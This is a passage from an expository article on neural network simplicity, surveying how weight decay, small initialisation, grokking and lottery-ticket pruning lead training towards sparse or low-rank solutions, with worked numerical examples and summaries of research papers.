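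### Many networks for one function

Even perfect data cannot identify a unique graph when several graphs compute the same function. For example, the exclusive-or network with skip connections has one layered version with seven nonzero weights and two zeros, and another with six nonzero weights and no zeros.

All three penalties are lower for the version without zeros. It has fewer nonzero weights, and after the best rescaling of each hidden unit, the absolute weights add up to 6.8 instead of 8 and the squared weights to 8.5 instead of 9.7. The network that minimises a penalty may therefore not match the graph that someone had in mind for the function.

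Janik and Nowak (2020), in *Neural networks adapting to datasets*, applied L1 to a graph whose nodes were not arranged in layers. They started with 60 nodes, each a small block of image-processing layers, and connected every node to all later ones. They penalised the edge strengths during training, then removed every edge below a fixed cut-off, with almost no loss of accuracy. This removed 98.8% of the edges for coloured handwritten digits, 83.1% for CIFAR-10 photographs, and 78.8% for the same photographs cut into pieces and shuffled. On average, 12.5 nodes remained for the digits and about 48 for each set of photographs.

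Across ten random starts, graphs for the same dataset had similar numbers of nodes, path lengths and other summary features. Janik and Nowak speculate that the graphs reflect a hidden structure in each task, and graphs for harder tasks did keep more connections. But agreement on summary features is weaker evidence of such a structure than agreement on individual edges would be. All the edges also started at the same strength by design, and nobody knows the true graph for recognising photographs. An experiment that generated its data from a known graph would test recovery better.

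Different weights can produce the same function, so *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) measures sparsity by the number of hidden units the function needs. The paper studies ReLU networks with a single input, one hidden layer and an unpenalised straight-line term. These networks produce functions made of straight pieces, which need one hidden unit for each bend.

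A unit v·ReLU(wx + b) bends at t = −b/w and changes the slope there by |vw|. If weight decay ignores the bias, the penalty for the bend is |vw|, wherever it is. Including the bias changes the penalty to |v|√(w² + b²) = |vw|√(1 + t²), which is larger for bends far from zero.

For example, we can fit the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) with two bends, at x = 1 and x = 2, each raising the slope by ½, or with a single bend at x = 1.5 that raises it by 1. If the bias isn't penalised, both functions have a total penalty of 1, as do infinitely many smoother curves. If it is, the total is ½√2 + ½√5 ≈ 1.825 for two bends and √3.25 ≈ 1.803 for one, so minimising the penalty favours the simpler function.

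Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the biases are penalised, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is always unique. This fit also has the fewest possible bends, provided the data never curve the same way through six or more consecutive points. They give a counterexample with six such points. In an experiment with 200 hidden units, the network trained with a penalty on the biases had two bends, the minimum for its data. The network trained without that penalty had an extra bend and a nearly smooth curve in place of a sharp corner.

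The size of this effect depends on how far the points are from zero. If we move the four points 100 units to the right, the single bend still has the lower penalty, but by only about 0.0000001 instead of 0.02. Centring the inputs should therefore make the effect stronger.

### Few weights, few units or low rank

A network can also be simple because its layers pass on little independent information. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication by it, and its singular values measure how much it stretches each one. A sparse matrix need not have low rank, since a layer that copies 1,000 values has only 1,000 nonzero weights but has rank 1,000. A low-rank matrix need not be sparse either, because a layer of 1,000 units that each add up the same 1,000 values has rank 1 and a million nonzero weights.

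In a network with linear units and one hidden layer, the weights multiply into a single matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues explain that the smallest weight decay penalty needed to represent this matrix is the sum of its singular values, known as the trace norm. Weight decay is therefore an L1 penalty on the singular values, and it can set some of them to zero while leaving every entry of the matrix nonzero.

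Depth strengthens the effect, just as extra factors do for a single weight. Suppose a linear network has L weight matrices with enough units between them. For a given product of the matrices, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, averaged over the L matrices, is Σσᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are the singular values of the product. The matrix that copies 1,000 values has 1,000 singular values of 1, so its average is 1,000 at any depth. The adding-up matrix has a single singular value of 1,000, so its average is 1,000^(2/L), which falls as depth increases.

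| Weight matrices in the network | Copying 1,000 values | Adding up 1,000 values in every unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 |

With one matrix, weight decay charges the sparse map far less than the low-rank one. With ten, the order is reversed.

Part of this carries over to ReLU networks. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is a linear map, the product of its weight matrices after we set the rows of inactive units to zero. Zeroing rows cannot increase the sum of squared weights, so a ReLU network with L matrices has a sum of at least L·Σσᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are now the singular values of that local map. In a very deep network, each term σᵢ^(2/L) is close to 1 unless σᵢ is extremely small, so the bound is roughly the depth times the rank.

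Weight decay favours few distinct units in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and low rank in a deep linear network, but it does not directly favour setting individual weights to zero in either. For deep ReLU networks, the bound shows that high rank incurs a large penalty, but it does not prove that training finds a low-rank solution or that such a solution would fit the data.

The bound also means that weight decay penalises a graph and its layered copy differently. In the layered version of the 100-unit graph with 100 outputs, the pass-through units add 4,950 weights of 1, which increase the sum of squares by 4,950. The original graph computes the same function using skip connections, which don't need these extra weights.

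## Does training favour simple solutions when no penalty asks for them?

If a linear predictor has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights usually fit every example exactly. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, for instance, the weights can move in 900 independent directions without changing any training output. Huang and colleagues note that an overparameterised network generally has infinitely many perfect fits too. All of these fits have zero training error, so the error cannot determine which one training reaches. That depends on the starting weights and the algorithm, and their tendency to lead to some fits rather than others is called the implicit bias of training.

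Like the two exclusive-or networks with zero training error, different weights that fit the same training data can give different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a predictor computes ax₁ + bx₂, and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. Any weights (a, b) with 2a + b = 2 fit it, including (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2). For the new inputs (0, 1), these three predict 0, 0.4 and 2.

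### Two weights and a starting value

Among all the weights (a, b) that fit perfectly, (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute weights, and (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from (0, 0) without a penalty reaches (0.8, 0.4), because every step is a multiple of the inputs (2, 1) and so keeps a equal to twice b.

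In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) write each weight as u² − v² and train u and v instead. The predictor can still represent the same functions. If every u and v starts at the same number α, every weight starts at zero regardless of α, but α still determines which solution training reaches.

The derivative of the error with respect to u or v is proportional to that number's own size, so u and v grow or shrink by compounding. With very small steps, the weights at any moment are

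a = α²(e^(4s) − e^(−4s)), b = α²(e^(2s) − e^(−2s)),

where s starts at zero and increases until 2a + b = 2. The exponent for a is twice as large because its input is twice as large.

| Starting value α | a | b | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 | 0.915 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 0.990 |

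Starting from α = 0.01, the u² term of a grows about 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1. In the same time, the u² term of b grows only 100-fold, to 0.01, and then stops because no error remains. Starting from α = 10, the u² term of a rises only from 100 to 100.4, while its v² term falls to 99.6. Compounding makes no difference over such small changes, so the result is the same as for ordinary gradient descent.

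Woodworth and colleagues prove the general rule for any number of weights and examples. If training reaches a perfect fit, it is the one that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

and the βᵢ are the weights. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the L2 solution. For large z it is close to |z| ln |z|, and as α shrinks the minimiser approaches the L1 solution. Theorists call the two extremes the kernel (or lazy) regime and the rich regime.

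The difference affects how many examples are needed. If only r of d inputs matter, the L1 solution needs on the order of r ln d examples and the L2 solution on the order of d. When five of 1,000 inputs matter, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

However, the starting values may have to be extremely small. If the training example were a + 0.9b = 1 instead, the L1 solution would still be (1, 0), but b would grow almost as fast as a. Getting b down to 0.01 would require α to be about 10⁻¹⁰, and training would start very slowly from such small values. Writing each weight as a difference of cubes or higher powers allows much larger starting values. As the starting values approach zero, training still minimises the L1 norm, whereas weight decay on three or more factors gives a penalty closer to L0.

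In this model, each weight has its own u and v, but in an ordinary network many connections share the same factors, and small starting values can favour low-rank matrices over individual zero weights. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for a restricted class of matrix problems and observe it in experiments on a broader class. A wider network needs smaller starting values to stay in the rich regime. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting values were at the edge of the kernel regime, so the bias towards sparse solutions is probably partial in practice.

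### Double descent

Implicit bias helps explain why adding parameters can reduce a model's error on new data (test error) after first increasing it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the classical picture as a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as it overfits. If the model keeps growing after it can fit the training set perfectly, test error may fall a second time, a pattern known as double descent.

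Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the curve with a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the target. Suppose the target and the noise in each copy all have variance 1, and there are 20 training examples. With d copies, for d below 19, the expected squared error of least squares on new data is

19 / ((d + 1)(19 − d)).

The error is 0.53 for one copy, falls to 0.19 for nine and rises to 1 for eighteen. With 19 or 20 copies it is infinite, because the fit is exact or nearly so and may need huge weights of opposite sign that cancel on the training examples. With more copies than examples there are many exact fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. That solution spreads the weight over all the copies, so their noise averages out. As the number of copies grows, the error falls towards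 about 0.003.

The second descent here comes from spreading weight across the inputs, the opposite of sparsity. Spreading helps because every input carries some information about the target. If only a few inputs mattered, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares would work poorly, as in the example with 1,000 inputs.

Wilson uses such cases to argue that double descent and the success of models with more parameters than examples are not peculiar to deep learning. Wilson traces double descent back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, thirty years before Belkin and colleagues made it well known. As the common principle, Wilson proposes a soft inductive bias, which means allowing a very flexible set of functions but favouring the simple ones. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 can fit a straight line without overfitting if the penalty on each coefficient rises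 steeply with the power of its term.

An old bound makes the idea precise. Before looking at the data, we give each possible function h a prior probability P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every h on new data then exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Functions with short descriptions can have high prior probability, which tightens the bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new examples. If a trained network compresses to 8,000 bits and there are 50,000 training examples, the bound on this gap is about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many weights the network had before compression. Wilson cites a bound of this type by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 image set for a network with millions of parameters.

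The bound explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training finds one. Wilson suggests that as networks grow, a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise. Almost any method of finding a good fit would then find one that generalises. Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew random weights until the training loss was low and obtained networks that generalised competitively. Wilson still calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

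### Random weights and simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity by how poorly its string compresses.

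The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. They used tanh as the activation function because the spread of the random weights then changes how strongly the network favours simple functions. With ReLU, the spread made hardly any difference. They then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit any such training set, and one chosen uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs.

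Networks trained with a spread of 1 generalised well on simple targets. Those with a spread of 8 did much worse, even though they could represent the same functions and also fitted the training data. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. With a spread of 1, it also roughly halves the probability of each function, so the two effects cancel and no level of complexity dominates. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this bias towards simplicity is too weak to stop complex functions from dominating, because there are so many more of them.

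Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find, by combining how likely random weights are to produce functions of each complexity with how well those functions fit the data. The predictions were accurate, which agrees with Wilson's argument that the details of the training algorithm matter less than how common each function is among random weights. But the spread of the starting weights also changed the result, as α does in the two-weight model, so the choice of starting distribution is part of what makes training favour simple functions.

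In this experiment, simplicity describes the function a network computes, not its weights. A network with random weights often computes a function as simple as a constant, even though none of its weights are zero.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data quickly but does badly on new data for a long time, then improves sharply. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Researchers first reported it under that name in 2022, in small networks learning tasks such as modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock.

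Weight decay produces a simple version of it in the two-weight model. If training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of all the u² and v², each u and v also shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt) over time t. The weights at time t are therefore almost exactly where training without weight decay would have ended if it had started from αe^(−λt) instead of α.

With α = 1 and λ = 0.001, weight decay slowly replaces the L2 solution with the sparse one. Training first reaches (0.803, 0.394), the row of the table for α = 1. At time 2,300 (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), it has moved to the row for α = 0.1, and at time 4,600 to the row for α = 0.01. If the target depends only on x₁, the error for the new inputs (0, 1) falls from 0.39 to 0.01 while the training error stays close to zero.

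Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general form of this for very small λ. The weights first follow almost the same path as without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions with minimal training error. At times of order 1/λ, they then drift along that set in the direction that reduces the sum of their squares. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, explains that in linear models only weight decay moves the weights in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. The drift improves predictions on new data only if the smaller weights happen to give a better function, which the theorem of Boursier and colleagues does not guarantee.

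*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) measured sparsity while a network grokked. The inputs were strings of 40 bits, and the target was the parity of three of those bits. The network had 1,000 examples from which to identify the three. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained with a weight decay of 0.01. At intervals, the researchers removed the units with the smallest incoming weights and counted how many the network needed to keep its predictions the same.

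The number of units the network needed fell by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new data jumped. Across five runs, the final networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. The incoming weights of those few units grew rapidly shortly before the jump, while the rest decayed. Four hidden units are enough for this task, so training did not find the smallest network.

A network can grok without becoming so sparse. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a hidden layer of 256 units on addition modulo 31, and calculated the effective number of units from the sizes of the layer's outgoing weights. Under ordinary training, this number was nearly 256 when the network first fitted the training data, and about 150 to 170 when its accuracy on new data reached 95%. They also trained networks with the gradients rescaled so that every unit received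 a signal of the same size. These networks used the same method of addition but spread it over 254 effective units, and their test accuracy was 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

According to Sager and colleagues, a unit stays in use if its gradient is large relative to the weight decay, and otherwise falls out of use. The compactness therefore comes mostly from the training method, and generalisation does not require it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) supports this conclusion. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the average time to grok from 10,100 steps to 2,300, but the first weight matrix ended training with a higher effective rank (116 compared with 71).

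Too much weight decay prevents learning. In the same experiments, a decay of 0.3 or more shrank the weights almost to zero, and accuracy stayed at chance. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which studies a network with about 12,000 parameters, reports that 90% of runs grokked with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1.

Researchers also disagree about whether the overall size of the weights causes grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold their total size fixed. On modular addition, the networks grokked at every size tested, but increasing the total by 10% roughly doubled the time they took. Shrinking the weights therefore affects when these networks generalise rather than whether they do. The relationship between weight size and grokking time changed in an attention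 model with layer normalisation, where the size of the weights no longer sets the scale of the function.

### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking does not always require weight decay. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, 20% of runs grokked without any. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Golechha that reports grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews with no weight decay, while the weights were growing.

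In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) explain how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label multiplied by a small number ε, so it determines the label. The other inputs are random noise. The predictor is linear, with ordinary weights on the noise inputs and a product uv as the weight on the core feature.

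One of their experiments uses 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01. By chance, the noise inputs can account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels. The weights on these inputs adjust quickly, and training accuracy is soon nearly perfect. The core weight compounds at a rate proportional to ε and to the remaining 10% of the variation, so it needs a time of order 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 to grow. Accuracy on new data rises only as the core weight grows and the noise weights shrink, because less variation is left for the noise inputs to explain.

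The accuracy curves don't show that training is unfinished. Once the network can gain nothing more from the noise inputs, its outputs have the right sign for about 99.9% of the training examples, but half the mean squared error is still about 0.05, so gradient descent still has error to reduce. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression tasks cannot grok without weight decay. That is compatible with continued learning here if fitting the data in a regression task means reaching zero squared error, because gradient descent without weight decay stops there.

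In classification, the usual loss never reaches zero, because larger weights can always make a correct answer more confident, so training can keep changing the solution even after the network classifies every training example correctly. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), training for long enough gives the rich bias even from arbitrarily large starting values, but this may take too long to matter in practice.

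Weight decay can remove the core feature, the only useful input, because its signal is weak. The core weight is a product of two factors, so weight decay acts on it as an L1 penalty, which is also what makes solutions sparse. The core feature's contribution to the output ends at 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that is negative, where q is the share of the variation that noise cannot explain. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a λ of 0.0001 leaves a contribution of 0.9, while a λ of 0.001 reduces it to zero and the network never generalises.

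### When the simple solution is wrong

Which solution counts as simple also depends on the units of the inputs. In the two-weight example, starting from small weights leads to (1, 0), which relies on x₁. Suppose x₂ is a length of 1 metre and we record it as 100 centimetres. The equation becomes 2a + 100b = 2, the smallest L1 norm is now at (0, 0.02), and starting from small weights leads to a predictor that relies on x₂. The training data contain the same information in both cases, so we cannot infer from the bias which input really determines the target. Standardising the inputs removes the arbitrary units, but training still favours whichever input is easiest to use.

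Such an input may be a shortcut that works only in the training data. For example, a network could classify photographs of cows by looking for grass and fail when a cow stands on a beach. Ordinary test data don't reveal the problem if they contain the same shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so we should be suspicious when a very simple model appears to solve one. The paper uses a small network to detect shortcuts, since anything such a network can learn on a hard task may be superficial.

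Training can sometimes identify false connections. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* starts from networks whose edges follow known interactions inside cells, adds false edges at random and tracks their weights. The tests used one synthetic dataset with a known answer and two datasets from immune cells. Training tended to prune the false edges by itself, and stronger L2 regularisation increased the effect. These networks began with most of their structure correct, which is easier than starting from a dense network with no information about the graph.

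### Weight decay in language models

Grokking experiments repeat a small dataset thousands of times. Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it, and weight decay has less memorisation to undo. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, find that weight decay lowers the training loss in this setting and has no regularising effect. They attribute the lower loss to a change in the effective learning rate, which is the size of each step relative to the weights.

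Halving all the weights in a layer followed by normalisation leaves the output unchanged, because normalisation cancels their scale. But a step of a given size then changes the weights by twice as large a proportion. The step size of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, hardly depends on the scale of the gradient, so smaller weights change faster relative to their size. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to networks without this exact invariance. They also find that weight decay keeps training stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision.

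Even with many passes through the data, weight decay may help for some reason other than making the sum of squared weights small. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers that ended with the same training loss and the same total weight size, yet had different test errors depending on the learning rate earlier in training. They propose that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the random noise of training from dying away, and that this noise steers the network towards functions less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

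"Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?" concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". That claim is too broad for small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where weight decay often determines whether a network generalises within the available training time. But the use of weight decay in language models is not evidence that training is removing unneeded connections.

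## Why train a large network to end up with a small one?

Researchers can often set 90% of a trained network's weights to zero, train the rest a little longer and lose no accuracy. But if they give the same sparse graph new random weights and train it from the start, it usually ends up less accurate. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports this for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet collection of photographs. AC/DC, a method that alternates dense and sparse training, produced a network with 90% zeros and an accuracy of 74.7%. The same sparse graph trained from new random weights reached only 70.6%. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the difference comes from the weights that training finds.

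### How a spare weight can help

Suppose the target is ReLU(x₁) and the network computes a·ReLU(w₁x₁). Any positive a and w₁ with aw₁ = 1 solve the task exactly. If training starts at a = 0.5 and w₁ = −0.5, the unit is inactive whenever x₁ is positive, so those examples have no effect on the weights. When x₁ is negative, the output should be 0 but is 0.25|x₁|, so training shrinks both weights towards zero. Once both reach zero, they stay there, as any two factors of a product do.

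Now add a second input, x₂, that is unrelated to the target, and start with w₁ = −0.3 and w₂ = 0.4. For the inputs (1, 1), the unit's total is 0.1, so the unit is active. The network outputs 0.05 instead of 1, so gradient descent raises w₁. Once w₁ is positive, w₂ only adds error, and training shrinks it. Pruning can then remove w₂, which leaves the same two-weight network that could not be trained on its own.

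Gadhikar and Burkholz proved in 2024 that the two-weight network, trained in very small steps from weights of equal size, finds the solution only if both weights start positive. Adding spare inputs lets the network also find the solution when only w₁ starts negative, but not when a starts negative.

Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, found a similar obstacle in ResNet-50. They looked for a path from the weights of a sparse network trained with a fixed mask to those of a better one produced by pruning, along which the training loss would not rise. The loss rose sharply along the straight line, and also along the best curves they could find using only the sparse networks' connections. It fell almost steadily along a curve that could use every connection of the dense network. They searched only simple curves, so a sparse path may still exist, but gradient descent with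 a fixed mask did not find one either.

### The lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a pruned network could train from scratch if it had the right initial weights. Their first network classified handwritten digits and had 266,000 weights, in layers of 300, 100 and 10 units.

1. Draw random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
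2. Train the network for 50,000 steps.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer, or 10% in the output layer.
4. Return the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the smaller network.

Seven rounds left 21.1% of the weights, about 56,000. Trained from its original starting values, this subnetwork reached its lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. With new random values, it took 2.51 times as long as with the original ones, and its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. After nine rounds, with 13.5% of the weights left, the subnetwork was more than 0.3 points more accurate than the full network. After fifteen rounds, it had about 9,500 weights and its accuracy had fallen back to the full network's.

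Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original starting values, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The winning weights moved further during training than the other weights, and did not start close to their final values.

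In this experiment, the starting values mainly affected how well the network did on new data. Every network that kept at least 5% of its weights reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, even when it was trained from new random values.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets. There are about 2^59,000 ways to keep 9,500 of the 266,000 weights. But most of these subnetworks share many weights, so the count greatly overstates the number of independent chances of finding a winning ticket.

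The procedure does not make training cheaper, because finding the 9,500-weight ticket requires fifteen rounds of training first.

### Rewinding to early weights

The original experiment did not work on larger networks with their usual training settings. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with two controls. One control kept the mask but drew new starting weights, and the other used a random mask. The last four columns give test accuracy in percent.

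| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Learned mask, original start | Learned mask, new start | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |

The original starting weights helped only the digit network. In ResNet-20 the learned mask was no better than a random one, though in VGG-16 it was about 1.5 points better.

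The remedy, called rewinding, was to return the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training. Going back to step 500 (0.8% of training) was enough for ResNet-20, and step 1,000 (1.6%) was enough for VGG-16. ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed weights from 5.5% of the way through training. The pruned networks then matched the full ones, while the two controls still fell short.

To find out what changes in those early steps, the researchers trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. When the copies split at step 0, the error partway along the line was as high as random guessing for all but the digit network, so the order of the data had led them to separate solutions. When they split later, the error hardly rose. At the highest levels of pruning, subnetworks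 matched full accuracy only if the error between their copies also hardly rose. The experiment shows that these two results occur together, but not that one causes the other.

### Do the starting weights matter?

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) concludes instead that the value of pruning lies in the architecture it finds. In the tests, pruned networks trained from new random weights did at least as well as those that kept their trained weights, and the original starting weights gave no advantage at the best learning rate.

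Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers removed. Liu and colleagues' main result concerns structured pruning, which removes whole units and leaves a smaller dense network. Ordinary random weights already suit dense networks. *DropNet* (2022) also found that the original starting weights made no difference after removing whole units, possibly because the learning rate was high.

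For individual weights, the result depends on how many are removed. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and train from new random values without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave no results beyond that level. With a learning rate that rose gradually from zero, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets after removing 98.5% of the weights, and new random values then gave much lower accuracy. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists findings on both sides. In its own comparison, keeping the trained weights generally worked better, by a significant margin on ImageNet.

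The signs of the weights seem to matter most. Gadhikar and colleagues took the masks from AC/DC, RigL (which moves connections during training) and STR (which uses soft thresholding), and trained each mask again from different starting weights. All three methods draw on the dense network during training. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 90% of its weights set to zero.

| Starting point | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
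|---|---|---|---|
| The method's own result | 74.68 | 73.75 | 73.65 |
| Learned mask and signs, random sizes | 74.88 | 73.74 | 73.77 |
| Learned mask and sizes, random signs | 70.94 | 72.40 | 68.35 |
| Learned mask, everything else random | 70.60 | 71.89 | 68.38 |

Specifying a mask that keeps 10% of the weights takes about 4.7 bits per kept weight, and recording each weight's sign takes one more. Here, the learned signs improve results by between 1.9 and 5.4 percentage points, while the learned sizes add almost nothing. However, these signs come from a finished training run. About half of them differ from the initial signs, as we would expect by chance. Most of the changes happen in the first ten passes through the data, which may be why rewinding works.

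A mask can also fail with new weights because hidden units have no fixed order. The mask may give unit 17 the connections for detecting vertical edges when another unit in the new network starts closer to that role. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) cites a result that, in certain networks, a mask found by rewinding can be reused without loss after the units are reordered to match.

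### Shuffling the mask

Choosing the mask before training would avoid having to train the dense network. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four ways to do this. SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the loss most, as estimated from the gradient. GraSP estimates how removing each weight would affect the gradients. SynFlow uses no data and scores each weight by the combined strength of the paths that run through it. The fourth method keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude.

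None of the four did as well as magnitude pruning after training. The table gives the largest share of weights that some of the methods could remove without losing accuracy.

| Method | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 20% | 20% |
| SynFlow, before training | 59% | 79% |
| SNIP, before training | 59% | 89.3% |
| Magnitude pruning, after training | 93.1% | 96.5% |

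The researchers then shuffled each mask within each layer. If a method had kept 30% of the connections in one layer and 5% in the next, the shuffled mask had the same percentages, but with connections picked at random. For all four methods, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting weights also made no difference. The per-layer percentages were therefore as useful as the choice of individual connections. With GraSP, accuracy did not change even when the researchers kept the weights it ranked for removal.

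Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. Before training, all the weights in a layer are independent draws from the same distribution, so the positions of the largest ones are already random. But the spread of the weights depends on the layer's number of inputs, d. With the common variance of 2/d, the standard deviation is 0.14 in a layer with 100 inputs and 0.014 in a layer with 10,000, so a cut-off of 0.02 removes about 11% of the first layer's weights and 84% of the second's. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) found that, for all the pruning methods it tested, shuffling or redrawing the weights barely changed the distribution of the surviving weights in each layer.

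Shuffling can improve SynFlow because SynFlow scores connections by the paths that run through them. When a unit loses an outgoing connection, fewer paths run through its incoming connections, so SynFlow is more likely to remove those next. In ResNet-18 with 96.5% of the weights set to zero, SynFlow removed 69% of the units entirely, and shuffling reduced this to 3.5%.

If a mask is taken after training, shuffling it or redrawing the weights reduces accuracy, so these masks contain useful information about individual connections. Whether a mask contains this information depends on when pruning happens as well as on the method. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning later in training, accuracy rose and the masks became sensitive to shuffling.

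A network can be pruned well before the sizes of its weights reliably indicate which ones to keep. In VGG-16, the mask from the end of training already worked well when applied to the weights from step 2,000, but magnitude pruning did not reach the same accuracy until step 26,000. Better methods for early pruning may exist, but these four methods used very different signals and failed in much the same way.

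### Good subnetworks that need no training

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the further claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates the target network without any training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof, for dense ReLU networks. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a far smaller random network is enough.

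A sum of random weights can approximate each target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.47 and the random weights are 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.94 and 0.17. The closest single weight is 0.62, which is off by 0.15, but 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 is off by 0.01. If an input x feeds five linear units through these weights and the output adds up the units, removing all but the 0.81 and −0.35 units leaves an output of 0.46x.

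To get a single random number within ε of the target, we need on the order of 1/ε numbers. Subsets are much more efficient, because n numbers have 2^n of them. A theorem by Lueker from 1998 says that

n ≥ C ln(2/min(ε, δ))

numbers, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, are enough. Here C is a constant, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −½ and ½ has a subset whose sum is within ε of it. Reducing ε and δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 less than doubles this n, whereas 1/ε grows a hundredfold.

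With ReLU units, separate subsets are needed for positive and negative inputs, just as separate units are needed for copying. A unit with a positive incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b contributes abx when x is positive and nothing when x is negative. The products ab from one subset of these units sum to approximately the target weight for positive inputs. Units with negative incoming weights do the same for negative inputs.

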